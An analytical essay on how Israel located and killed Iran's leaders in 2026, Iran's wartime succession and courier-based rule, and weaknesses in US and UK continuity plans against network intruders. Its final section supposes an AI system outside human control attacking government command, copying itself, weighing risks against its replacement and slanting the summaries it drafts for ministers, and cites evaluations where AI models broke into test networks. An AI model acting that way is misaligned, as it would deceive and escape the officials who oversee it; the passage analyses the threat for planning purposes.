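| Supreme leader | Nobody | Ali Khamenei | Mojtaba Khamenei |
| Commander of the Revolutionary Guards | Hossein Salami | Mohammad Pakpour | Ahmad Vahidi |
| Chief of staff of the armed forces | Mohammad Bagheri | Abdolrahim Mousavi | Ali Abdollahi |

By late March, the Israeli military counted more than 250 other senior Iranian officials killed since the war began, or about nine a day. Israel had an interest in reporting a high figure, and "senior" can be defined broadly.

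Israeli officials told the Inquirer they were still amazed by how exposed their targets had been. The United States had assembled its largest force in the region in two decades, and the leadership compound had tunnels and bunkers beneath it, yet Khamenei and his commanders met above ground. The officials thought the danger was obvious because talks with Washington had broken off. However, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes the war as starting in the midst of diplomatic efforts. Iran's leaders may have believed they had more time. American dispersal plans in 1980 also depended on a leader recognising the danger in time.

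### How Israel found them

Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Israel recruited informers inside the Iranian government and broke into thousands of systems, including street cameras and payment platforms. Iran had also made surveillance easier by routing the country's communications through central hubs so that it could cut off the internet during unrest. Officials' calls and messages went through the same hubs, so an intruder there could collect messages from advisers, bodyguards and relatives without breaking into each person's phone.

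A leader who never uses a phone can still be tracked through the phones of people around him. In 2025 Iran cracked down on phone use by leaders' bodyguards because it suspected the phones had revealed the leaders' movements. The officials said this slowed them only for a while, because guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended.

All this produced far more data than analysts could read, so Israel built a classified AI platform to search it for clues to leaders' locations and behavior. Raz Zimmt, who served in Israeli military intelligence and now studies Iran at an Israeli research institute, told the newspaper that AI had let Israel use data that had always been available but impossible to process.

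Combining sources can locate a leader even when no single source is much use alone. Suppose a leader could be in any of 10,000 buildings, and each clue rules out nine-tenths of those that remain. Four clues would leave one building. But the chance of a mistake grows with each clue. If each one is right 90% of the time, independently, all four are right only about 66% of the time, so a missile may hit the wrong building.

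The officials who gave this account were anonymous and had reasons to make the platform sound formidable. An Iranian commander who believes Israel can see everything will avoid phones, meetings and perhaps his own colleagues, which helps Israel even if the belief is wrong. The account also does not show how much the platform added to what informers already supplied. The killings are still good evidence that Israel could repeatedly find people who were trying to hide, whatever the method.

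### The stolen list of refuges

Israel also broke into databases in which Iran's security forces recorded crisis headquarters and fallback locations for leaders. An Israeli military official told the Inquirer that the information came from the Guards' intelligence wing, the armed forces and the police. If several services held such records, a breach of the least secure one could have exposed leaders' refuges.

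Any continuity plan could have this problem, because planners have to write down where leaders will go in order to have staff, fuel and radios ready there. Suppose an official could hide in any of 1,000 buildings, and an attacker can watch 20 of them. If the official picks a building at random, there is a 2% chance that the attacker is watching it. If the plan instead assigns 20 prepared sites and the attacker has the list, the attacker can watch all of them and the chance is 100%. Evacuating could then make the official easier to find than staying put.

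The government may not learn of the theft until somebody dies. Even then, replacing a bunker takes much longer than changing a password. Ukraine's defence minister stayed with friends in 2022 instead of at his assigned command post, but a whole government cannot easily do this, because most officials need equipment and colleagues to do their jobs.

### Choosing a leader under fire

Under Article 111 of Iran's constitution, when the supreme leader dies, a temporary council takes over, made up of the president, the head of the judiciary and a cleric from the Guardian Council, which vets laws and candidates. bne IntelliNews' *Mojtaba Khamenei chosen as new supreme leader* names the three who served in March: President Masoud Pezeshkian, Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei and Alireza Arafi. The Assembly of Experts, an elected body of 88 clerics, must then choose a new leader "as soon as possible", according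 to PBS News.

The council had less freedom to act than the leader had. It needed approval from three-quarters of the Expediency Council, which had several dozen members, to declare war or peace or to appoint the chief of staff or the commander of the Guards. The attack had just left both military posts vacant and made large meetings dangerous. In practice, Vahidi took over the Guards as acting commander. *6 months in, Iran's leaders are defying the U.S* (Keath and Rising, 2026) reports that he was formally confirmed only in August.

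The Assembly faced the same danger when it met. In early March Israel bombed its building in Qom, a religious centre south of Tehran, when dozens of members were due to gather there. According to the Inquirer, the members were unharmed because they were meeting online instead. An Israeli defence official said the strike was meant to stop the meeting, not to kill anyone in it. That account may be self-serving, since the strike missed the members. Some people did die, and the Assembly's statement, quoted in News First's *Iran Picks Mojtaba Khamenei as Supreme Leader* (2026), mourned several of its staff and security guards.

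The members now appear to have met in person for the final vote, although many outlets reported that it was also held online, including The Times of Israel in *Unconfirmed video shows Iranians shouting 'Death to Mojtaba'*. On 22 November, Iranian state media released a 53-second video of the result being read out to members in a hall. Isfahani (2026), in a Persian-language analysis republished by Gooya News, dates the session to 8 March and places the hall in a war museum in Qom. State television announced the new leader shortly after midnight, nine days after his father's death.

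He was Mojtaba Khamenei, who had been at the compound on 28 February. The strike badly injured him, and Israeli officials think he survived partly because he had stepped into the garden.

The secrecy that protected the voters also made the vote easier to question. In Iran International's *Cleric says some Assembly members not informed of meeting* (2026), a member says some clerics who were in the city missed the session because nobody had told them about it. NDTV cites reports that Guards commanders phoned and visited members beforehand to secure votes for Mojtaba, and that his opponents had little time to speak. An assembly that has to meet secretly at short notice depends on whoever arranges transport and decides whom to tell, and in wartime that is likely to be the security services.

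### Fighting without headquarters

Iran's armed forces hit back before the country had a new leader. They had been preparing for the loss of their headquarters since the 2000s, after watching American troops overthrow Iraq's highly centralised government. The Guards reorganised into about thirty provincial commands, each meant to keep fighting if it lost contact with Tehran. They called this mosaic defence, because an invader who destroyed one piece would still have to fight the others.

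Khamenei also prepared for his own death. Shortly before the war, the New York Times reported that he had named several layers of successors for the posts he personally appointed people to, told other leaders to name up to four replacements each, and authorized a small circle to make decisions if he could not be reached. To empty a post with four replacements, Israel would have had to find and kill five people in turn, instead of two if there were only one replacement, and by then some of the survivors would have changed their habits.

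These arrangements kept Iran's missile attacks going but made them hard to call off. On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was asked about an attack on Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. He replied that military units had become independent and somewhat isolated, and were following general instructions given in advance. On 7 March Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries and said that the interim council had decided to stop attacking them unless an attack on Iran came from their territory. Two days later, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026) that Iran had widened its attacks to oil and water facilities in the Gulf states.

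The units may not have received the council's decision, or the Guards may have ignored it. The two look the same from outside, and each side in Tehran had a reason to leave the matter vague. Araghchi needed to keep Oman as a mediator, so it suited him to blame an isolated unit. As long as the matter stayed vague, the Guards could keep attacking while the president apologised.

A commander with advance instructions can start firing without contacting anyone, but needs a message to know when to stop. Instructions that lapsed unless renewed would have limited attacks that nobody in Tehran wanted, but they would also have left units without authority to fire once their superiors were dead. A shaky ceasefire in April suggests that the central leadership had recovered enough contact and authority by then to halt most of the firing.

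### Government by courier

Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public or released a recording of his voice since his appointment. According to a New York Times report relayed by Open's *Wounded and in Hiding, Mojtaba Khamenei Governs Iran by Courier*, officials send him handwritten letters in sealed envelopes. A chain of trusted couriers takes the letters to his hideout by car and motorcycle, on highways and back roads, and his answers return the same way. ETV Bharat, drawing on the same report, adds that senior commanders do not visit him because Israel might trace him through their movements.

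This system denies an attacker the signals that helped kill his father, but it is slow. In May, American officials told CBS that his remoteness was delaying talks on ending the war. One of them, quoted in JBizNews' *Iran's Khamenei hidden behind 'labyrinth' of couriers, US intelligence reveals*, said that every piece of information Khamenei received was "dated". If a letter takes a day each way and he spends a day considering it, ten rounds of questions and answers would take a month, while by telephone they might take an afternoon.

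Each message sent by courier also adds to the risk that a hidden leader is found, so staying hidden longer means sending fewer messages. If five couriers carry each letter in turn, sending five letters and getting five replies takes 50 journeys. If an enemy has a 1% chance of following any one journey, it has about a 40% chance of following at least one. A long chain limits the damage when a courier is followed, because each courier needs to know only the next, but it adds people who might talk.

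Most of his subordinates were also hiding, often in bunkers for weeks at a time, according to the same American officials. i24NEWS' *Iran's supreme leader holed up in undisclosed location, slowing deal talks* reports that the Iranians negotiating with Washington struggled to communicate even within their own government. Because leaders could not meet safely, they had no quick way to debate a proposal and agree on an answer.

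The American officials had a motive to tell this story, since it blamed Tehran for the slow talks. Iranian negotiators could benefit from it too, because waiting for an answer from a distant superior gains them time. But Pezeshkian has publicly said that it was "very difficult to communicate with him at the moment". He had good reason to claim the opposite, so his remark is probably the best evidence that the problem is real.

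Accounts differ on how isolated Khamenei is. The Financial Times reported in May that he avoided electronic communication and had two committees reporting to him on the mediation, according to i24NEWS' *Mojtaba Khamenei runs the country through handwritten messages in hiding*. A month earlier, people close to his circle had told Reuters that he was joining meetings by audio conference, as Hafezi and McDowall reported in *Iran's new supreme leader has severe and disfiguring wounds, sources say*. He may have become more careful between the two reports, or one of them may be wrong, perhaps deliberately, since Iran would gain if its enemies looked for the wrong kind of signal.

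### Who is giving the orders?

Iranian officials insist that Khamenei is in charge. Reuters' sources, cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's Disfigured Supreme Leader Remains Invisible Six Months into an Existential War*, say that he receives all major reports and makes the final decision on every important issue. Zimmt, the Israeli researcher, also thinks that he makes the strategic decisions and that a collective below him influences them. But in late March, a senior Israeli security official described him as largely isolated and making decisions only "from time to time".

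Araghchi has never met Mojtaba Khamenei, but said at a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026 that this did not matter because the leader was "fully aware of everything" (Israel National News, *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei*, 2026). The Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il (2026) adds that the two have not spoken by telephone either. Other officials claim to have met Khamenei. Pezeshkian said in August that he had spent seven hours with him, and the judiciary announced in October that its chief had seen him, but gave no date or place and released no pictures.

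Akiva's *Iran's President Met New Supreme Leader In Total Darkness* relays a story from Iran International, a broadcaster based abroad that is critical of the government. The broadcaster claims that guards put Pezeshkian in the back of a blacked-out vehicle for a few minutes with a man he could not see, and that he later wondered whether the man was really Khamenei. The sources are anonymous, and Pezeshkian described a cordial conversation of two and a half hours. If the story is true, the president could identify the man only by his voice, which software can now imitate.

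A short video would settle much of the doubt, but it could also help an enemy find him. Isfahani located the Assembly's secret meeting by matching a decorative wall of sandbags and a wooden table in the background with photographs of other events in the same hall. Video also no longer convinces everyone. Critics called the first four seconds of that clip a forgery because three of the four men were motionless and only the fourth man's lips moved.

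There may also be political reasons to stay hidden. Haji Hosseini (2026), in Iran International's *Will Mojtaba Khamenei's absence help the Islamic Republic survive?*, points out that a visibly damaged leader would have to admit weakness, and a healthy one would have to answer for the war. Article 111 lets the interim council stand in for a leader who is temporarily unable to serve because of illness or injury, but invoking it would mean admitting that he could not govern. While his condition is unknown, commanders can keep issuing orders in his name. Haji Hosseini argues that this becomes harder with time, because it is increasingly difficult to tell real orders from fabricated ones.

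The uncertainty has already affected policy. The government signed a preliminary agreement with the United States in June and said it had Khamenei's consent, but some hardline outlets claimed that he opposed the talks behind it. Khamenei said in a written statement that he had reservations but had let the agreement proceed. Alex Vatanka, an Iran specialist at the Middle East Institute, told Reuters that rival factions "can all claim to know what the leader really wants". A member of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, said he believed Khamenei was making the key decisions but that the lack of even a photograph was damaging morale.

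Power has moved towards the security services. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran's new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* reported in July that the war had largely sidelined leaders with civilian backgrounds, including Pezeshkian and Araghchi. Araghchi said that month that a six-member committee had led the nuclear talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*. In August, Khamenei put Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guards in the 1980s and 1990s, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council, which sets security policy. Azizi (2026) writes in *Tehran Games* that the appointment effectively made Rezaei Khamenei's representative on war and peace.

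Hiding the leader probably contributed to this shift. He depends on the people who guard him and carry his letters, and they can influence what he hears and what others hear from him. In July the Associated Press reported that Vahidi, who had himself been out of public view for months, was one of the few people believed to be in direct contact with him (Fortune (2026)). But the Guards were powerful before the war and Khamenei had long been close to them, so they might have gained influence even if he had been able to work from an office.

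### Why did the state survive?

Araghchi said in Doha that the system had survived the loss of its leader and top commanders because it was "based on institutions and not individuals". He would want Iran's enemies to believe this whether or not it is true, because it implies that further killings would be pointless.

The events of March partly support him. A lawful council was in place while the Assembly chose a leader, acting commanders filled the empty posts, and the forces kept firing throughout. Iran also had a large, old bureaucracy, which studies of leadership killings associate with survival.

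Others point out that the United States and Israel did not send an army to take Tehran, so mosaic defence never faced the invasion it was meant to resist. They also note that Iranians did not rise up. The authorities had killed thousands of protesters in January, and during the war government supporters held nightly rallies that also intimidated potential dissenters. People who might have protested in March had to fear both the Basij and the bombing. Keath and Rising found no sign of new protests by late August, even as basic goods became harder to afford.

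The attackers were also under pressure to stop. Iran could halt most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and the United States had used up many of its interceptor missiles. A state with badly damaged command can hold out for a month if its enemy then agrees to a ceasefire.

Iran's survival is only weak evidence for choosing between these explanations, because it was likely under both. Suppose Iran had a 90% chance of surviving if decentralised command worked well, and an 80% chance if it worked badly but nobody invaded or rebelled. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 53% confident that it worked well after learning that Iran survived. Iran's continued attacks in the days after 28 February are stronger evidence. If they had a 90% chance of happening with good delegation and a 20% chance without it, they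 would raise that confidence from 50% to 82%.

Decentralised command therefore probably explains much of Iran's ability to fight in early March. It explains much less about why the government is still in place, since provincial missile units could not have kept courts open, paid salaries or chosen a leader. The ordinary administration did those things, and no rival force could take over that administration.

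Israeli officials told the Inquirer in late March that the Iranian government was battered but stable, and that more militant subordinates had often replaced the people Israel killed. The officials had little to gain from admitting this, so it is more credible than their count of the dead. Iran's appointments since then are evidence against President Trump's claim that the war, which he had hoped would bring the government down, had instead produced a more reasonable set of leaders.

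In early December 2026 there was still no settlement. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Rezaei insisted that Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions. Vatanka thinks any genuine deal would need Khamenei's unmistakable approval. Iran's forces could fight in March on instructions they already had, but to end the war they would need new instructions that they believed came from Khamenei.

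## How would present continuity plans fare against an attacker inside the networks?

Iran's security services wrote down where leaders would hide, and Israel stole the records. American agencies also have to write down who would take over, where staff would go and how to reach them. FEMA's Federal Continuity Directive of August 2024 sets minimum requirements for nearly the whole executive branch, including the intelligence agencies and the Postal Service. Its methods suit a fire, a flood or a bomb but are much weaker against an intruder who leaves everything working.

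### What the 2024 directive requires

Each agency first identifies its essential functions, the tasks it cannot put off even in an emergency. Some of these support a short list of national functions that are needed to lead and sustain the country through a catastrophe and must never stop. The agency then uses four planning factors to work out what each task depends on, and looks for single points of failure.

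| Planning factor | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Staff and organisation | At least three successors for each leadership post, listed by position, with one far from headquarters where possible |
| Equipment and systems | Several ranked means of communication, and cards that give officials priority on the telephone network |
| Information and data | Copies of essential records, including orders of succession, that staff can reach from every alternate site |
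| Sites | An alternate site that can start work within 12 hours and continue for at least 30 days |

Staff travel to an alternate site in the same region as headquarters, while a devolution site is in another region. Alternate sites should have separate power, telephone and internet connections "whenever possible".

They also have to reproduce the systems and settings that staff use every day. This is sensible after a fire, because nobody has to learn new software in a crisis. But an intruder who can log in to the agency's ordinary systems may also be able to log in at the alternate site, so moving staff there might not shut the intruder out.

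### Four channels in a fixed order

For communications, the directive uses a scheme called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). An agency ranks its channels in advance, and staff work down the list "until contact can be established". The examples in the table are FEMA's, and the last column lists infrastructure that such systems often share.

| Tier | FEMA's example | Is anyone listening? | What it may share with higher tiers |
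|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Public telephone networks, office networks and the internet | Yes, it is in daily use | Not applicable |
| Alternate | A mobile phone with voice and data | Often, alongside the primary | The phone companies' cables and control systems |
| Contingency | A satellite phone with voice and data | Rarely, unless people arrange it beforehand | The public telephone network, if the call goes to an ordinary phone |
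| Emergency | A mobile radio system | Often only when the others fail | Leased lines or internet links between masts, in some systems |

PACE works reasonably well when a communication channel fails. If a digger cuts the office cable, staff pick up a mobile phone, and if the masts lose power, they try a satellite phone. Two satellite phones on the same network can usually bypass the local telephone companies, and two radios within range of each other need no equipment between them. FEMA also recommends keeping a range of channels, including high-frequency radio.

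However, FEMA ranks the tiers by convenience rather than independence. An agency could fill the top three with services that all pass through one carrier, and a failure at that carrier would then disable all three. The priority cards don't help with this, because they only give an official's call priority on a crowded public network. They don't work if the network is down, and they offer no protection if an intruder controls it.

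The scheme does badly against eavesdropping. An intruder who only listens leaves the primary channel working, so staff keep using it and never move to the second tier. An attacker who cannot read one channel might also disrupt it to push staff onto another that is easier to overhear.

False messages are worse still, because someone who receives a forged order on the primary channel has established contact, so PACE gives them no reason to try another. Headquarters might discover the forgery and try to warn its field offices by satellite phone, but by FEMA's own description, the people at the other end are probably not monitoring it.

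An agency could fix part of this with two extra rules. Staff would leave a channel when they suspected an intruder as well as when it failed, and they would confirm the most important orders on a second tier even if the first seemed fine. The confirmation rule is more useful because it doesn't depend on somebody noticing the intruder.

### How long an intruder can go unnoticed

In 2023, CISA tested a federal agency's defenses by sending its own hackers against the agency without warning the defenders. CISA reported in July 2024 that the team had broken in and gone undetected for five months.

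If defenders have a 1% chance each day of noticing an intruder, the intruder has about a 74% chance of going undetected for 30 days and a 37% chance of going undetected for 100. Raising the daily chance to 5% would cut the 30-day figure to about 21%. Adding a fifth or sixth backup channel would make no difference while the intruder goes unnoticed, because nobody would have switched away from the first channel.

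The 12-hour deadline for opening an alternate site has the same limitation. If an intrusion goes unnoticed for 150 days, opening the site in six hours instead of twelve would shorten the agency's total exposure by less than 0.2%.

### Salt Typhoon

The best-known recent intrusion affected the companies that provide FEMA's first two tiers. On 13 November 2024, the FBI and CISA announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecommunications companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

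By the end of December the White House had counted nine American companies as victims, and officials thought the campaign had been going on for one or two years. In August 2025 the FBI said the hackers had affected about 200 American organisations and had been active in 80 countries.

One of the victims was a state's Army National Guard, which governors call out in emergencies. In July 2025, NBC News reported on a Homeland Security memo that said the hackers had extensively compromised the Guard unit's network between March and December 2024. The hackers had collected data that the unit exchanged with its counterparts in every other state.

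Telephones kept working throughout, so a PACE plan would have given nobody a reason to stop using them. Records of who calls whom can reveal a leader's advisers and, during an exercise, much of the continuity staff, even without the content of the calls. There is no public evidence that the hackers altered calls or sent false messages. But on 18 December 2024, CISA advised people at high risk to assume that their mobile communications were open to "interception or manipulation".

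It told them to use only apps with end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the receiver's. The telephone company cannot read the message, so officials can keep using a network that an intruder has entered. This protects against eavesdropping better than moving to a satellite phone does. It does not help if the intruder shuts the network down or gets into one of the devices.

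### What officials actually used

Three months after that advice, senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in the Signal group that accidentally included a journalist. Signal was one of the apps CISA had suggested. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told senators that his agency had put Signal on his work computer and permitted its use.

The Pentagon's inspector general was more critical of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a report released in December 2025. Hegseth had used his personal phone and an unapproved app to send details of the strikes two to four hours before they took place. The inspector general accepted that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the information, but concluded that sending it this way could have endangered American pilots and the mission. The report also described the case as one instance of a department-wide problem. Because the app had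 automatically deleted some messages, investigators had to rely partly on the version published by the journalist's magazine, The Atlantic.

Deleted messages are a problem for continuity as well as for investigators, since a successor may need to know what the last leader decided. Archiving messages preserves that record, but it can also let hackers steal many people's messages at once. Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, who had set up the group, was photographed a few weeks later using an altered version of Signal that archived messages. Within days, hackers broke into TeleMessage, the company that supplied it. Reuters examined the stolen data in May 2025 and found messages from more than 60 government users, including disaster responders, members of the Secret Service and at least one person at the White House.

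Officials sometimes have good reason to turn to a commercial app. In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had entered the networks of several federal departments through SolarWinds, a supplier of network software. The Associated Press later reported that the acting homeland security secretary and other officials communicated over Signal on wiped phones in the following days. Leaving a compromised system for a separate one was the right response, but these officials ran the department responsible for federal cybersecurity and appear to have been improvising.

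### Telework, cloud records and lists of successors

The directive's other methods also handle loss better than the alternatives.

| Method | Loss | Eavesdropping or theft | False or altered information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telework | Survives the loss of an office, but not of power or the internet | Adds home networks and devices for an attacker to watch | An intruder with a stolen login may look like a member of staff at home |
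| Cloud records | Survive the loss of any one building | A single stolen login can expose a great deal | Automatic copying can spread an error to every copy |
| Electronic lists of successors | Easy to reach from many places | Show whom to target and where they may be | Can lead staff to the wrong person or telephone number |

FEMA recognises some of this risk, and tells agencies not to make telework their only or main option because it depends on commercial power and communications. It lists cyberattacks among the events in which telework might fail. Agencies must also be able to do their essential work without telework. But FEMA's stated concern is mainly that home workers will lose their connection, and it is harder to plan for a connection that still works but that an intruder can also use.

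A Chinese hacking campaign in 2023 showed that a cloud service can keep running normally while intruders read the email on it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that reported in April 2024, the hackers got into Microsoft email accounts at 22 organisations, including the account of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had forged the credentials that Microsoft's service used to verify users, which gave them the same access as genuine users. The State Department noticed only because it paid for extra activity logs and had written its own alert to search them. An agency with a cheaper subscription could have seen no sign of the intrusion.

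Every agency must also prepare an essential records packet, on paper or in electronic form, and keep a copy at its alternate sites. The packet contains the names and telephone numbers of leaders and continuity staff, the locations of records, information about the alternate sites, and the continuity plan itself. Someone arriving at an unfamiliar building in a crisis needs all of these, so it makes sense to keep them together. But anyone who stole a packet would learn most of what the agency intended to do. FEMA requires agencies to protect the plans, but splitting up the packet would make them safer, and staff at one site seldom need to know where all the others are.

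Altered contact lists are a subtler danger. Someone who calls back to check a suspicious call will reach the impersonator again if the number comes from a directory the attacker has changed. A dated paper copy in a safe would expose the change if someone compared the two. The directive suggests paper copies as an alternative way to access records, but it lets agencies keep all their records electronically.

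### American policy since 2025

President Biden issued a new National Continuity Policy on 19 January 2025, his last full day in office. Two months later, President Trump ordered a review of it. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave the national security adviser 180 days to examine all national continuity policies and recommend changes to "modernize and streamline" them. The deadline passed in September 2025, and the White House does not appear to have published any result.

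The same order called for a resilience strategy within 90 days. IANS's *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats* (2026) reported that Trump released it on 24 June 2026, which was about a year late. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for distributing command and coordination across US regions, with secure communications between them. It also aims to limit an adversary's ability to "intrude, disrupt, or manipulate", which covers eavesdropping and forgery as well as loss. It gives no budget, timetable or test for any of this.

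Distributing command across regions would make it much harder to disable the government with a few bombs. Against an intruder inside the networks, the benefit depends on whether the regions also have separate software, logins and suppliers.

The strategy rejects the "all-hazards" approach, under which a government prepares general capabilities for any kind of disaster. Under the strategy, officials should instead measure risks and spend where the return is highest, using realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". It gives no examples of such scenarios. A combined attack on a country's leaders and networks can hardly qualify, since Iran had suffered one four months earlier. An official could more easily dismiss an attack by an AI system outside human control, because it has no precedent.

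Flood risk can be measured well because floods have a long record. For an attack that has never happened, one expert might put the chance at 0.1% a year and another at 2%, with no record to show which is closer. Over 20 years, the first estimate implies a 2% chance of at least one attack and the second a 33% chance. A planner could treat the attack as speculative or as a priority, depending on which estimate they used.

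Other parts of the government seem readier to plan for the worst. Two weeks before the strategy came out, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* that CISA would direct agencies to plan first against the most devastating cyberattacks.

Meanwhile, the administration has weakened some of the bodies that find and study intrusions. In January 2025 it dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating Salt Typhoon. That November, the Federal Communications Commission withdrew a ruling that had required telephone companies to secure their networks, arguing that the ruling was ineffective and went beyond the law. An article in War on the Rocks describes state officials scrambling to replace cybersecurity services that CISA and other federal bodies used to provide. It accepts that CISA needed reform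 but calls the cuts "strategic incoherence" for an administration that says resilience is central. The criticism seems fair, because the strategy gives more responsibility to the states, few of which could detect a foreign intelligence service on their own.

### Britain's plans

Britain has kept the all-hazards approach. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report published on 14 July, explains that officials prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of each major risk. They assess how likely each risk is over the next two to five years. Plausibility is also a matter of judgement, but the method at least makes officials write down a bad case before they decide how much to spend on it.

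The government has begun a Home Defence Programme to bring military and civilian planning together. It is updating the War Books, the central instructions for how departments would respond to a conflict threatening the British mainland, and it will hold a national exercise in 2027 for everyone from ministers to local emergency services. It is also upgrading a Resilient Voice System for emergency telecommunications. The work covers 47 sites, and the Cabinet Office expects to upgrade five more by the end of March 2027.

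The UK's *Government Cyber Action Plan*, published in January 2026, repeats an official finding that the cyber risk to government is "critically high", and adds that too many systems are prone to accidental failure. A year earlier, the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported that 58 critical government computer systems had significant gaps in cyber resilience. Departments were also using at least 228 outdated systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable those were.

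The July report mentions deepfakes only as a source of fake news that could divide communities and reduce trust in institutions. It does not discuss a deepfake of a minister giving orders to officials, or who would take over if ministers died. The War Books may cover both. In November, the Cabinet Office also issued a *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), which gives departments a common baseline for assessing their own preparations. Self-assessment is a poor way to find an intruder, as the agency that CISA's hackers entered would presumably have rated itself higher before the test than after it. This year, for the first time, a dedicated team also challenged the government's internal assessment of its readiness, but the results are not public.

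### Are the present plans good enough?

The American directive is defensible as it stands. Most emergencies that close a government office are ordinary, such as a burst pipe, one of FEMA's own examples. A list of four channels is easy to remember under stress, and most of the equipment is already available. Giving every agency a separate network would be expensive, and staff who seldom used it might not know how to work it when they needed to. FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) also puts hostile states "at the forefront" of current threats, alongside the climate, and mentions cyberattacks.

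The government also has plans that outsiders cannot see. A separate directive sets minimum standards for communications at some headquarters and alternate sites, and nuclear commanders have their own networks and codes. The president may therefore have better communications than a mobile phone, even if a public document lists none.

But classified systems protect only the conversations held on them. The officials in the Yemen group had access to the most secure communications the government owns, and they used a commercial app because it was quicker. CISA's 2023 test also examined what an agency's defenders did in practice, not what its published plan required. These cases don't show how the classified systems would perform, but they give good reason to doubt that people would reliably switch to them in time.

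Cost is a stronger argument against new networks than against better habits, because it would cost very little to keep a paper list of successors, check major orders on a second channel and have someone monitor that channel at fixed times. These habits would slow some decisions, and agencies would have to practise them. Exercises would need to include false orders sent over working telephones as well as telephone failures, because everyone notices a dead line. The Cabinet Office has not said whether Britain's 2027 exercise will include a false order.

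## What changes if the attacker is an AI system outside human control?

An AI system acting on its own would have no government behind it to punish or bargain with. The intruders in American networks so far have worked for somebody. A government that catches Chinese hackers can complain to Beijing or retaliate, and the attack on Iran stopped partly because Iran could hurt its attackers if they continued.

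Researchers call this loss of control. Gruetzemacher uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which nobody controls the AI systems involved and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. No publicly known incident meets that definition, but smaller failures have happened. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details.

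### Differences from a hostile state

An AI system can work around the clock and change its plan in minutes, while a human hacking team has to sleep, consult colleagues and wait for instructions. This leaves little time for slow procedures. For example, an American agency has 12 hours to open an alternate site, and a vice president needs the agreement of eight department heads to take over from a president who is not responding.

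An AI system can also run many operations at once, because it can copy itself wherever it finds enough computing power. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of getting into any one agency. A team that can try five agencies has about a 41% chance of getting into at least one, while a system that tries fifty at once has a chance of over 99%. These figures assume the attempts are independent, but copies of one system would share the same weaknesses, so a defence that stopped one copy might well stop them all.

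States can use AI to gain much of this speed and scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Preparing for fast attacks on many targets is therefore worthwhile whoever the attacker is.

An AI system has no capital city to threaten. Soviet planners had to consider what American missiles would do to Moscow, but destroying one data centre might leave copies of an AI system running in others. The system would still need data centres, networks, power and eventually robots and factories. People need most of these too, so a government that threatened to destroy them would partly be threatening its own people.

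Gruetzemacher nevertheless thinks deterrence is possible, because a system that doubted it could win might not try. Deterrence relies on the system weighing risks predictably. Deterrence could also fail if the system expected its developers to replace it soon, since it might then have little to lose by taking a large risk. Cold War analysts had the same worry about leaders who thought war was coming anyway.

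The system's aims might also be unknown. A state usually wants territory, a concession or a change of government, and its victims can offer some of that in exchange for a ceasefire. An AI system might want nothing a government could give, or might do enormous damage as a side effect of some other goal. Without knowing its aims, planners could not easily tell which officials were in danger or when they could safely come out of hiding.

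The most serious difference for command is that the attacker might already be inside the tools officials use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressure to bring AI into defence and other sensitive government work. Suppose a minister's staff use an AI system to summarise intelligence and draft orders. If the system leaves out one important report, the minister may make the wrong decision and sign the order with a genuine key. The order would pass every authentication check, as the false data of 1979 would have done. A human spy could mislead one minister this way, but an AI system used across a government could slant thousands of summaries in the same direction.

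### What AI systems could do in December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI systems can break into simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for its hardest network so far, a fictional company called Zero Energy. Two of the three OpenAI models it tested broke in on every run they completed.

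| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test network. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A model had first finished one of AISI's earlier tests, an attack on a small and weakly defended network, only in April. AISI reported that this model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

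The models started with a connection to the Zero Energy network but no login, and their task was to take administrative control of the part that held the company's research. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) explains that AISI gave them this objective and nothing else. The network had no planted weakness, so the models had to form hypotheses, run experiments and build some of their own tools.

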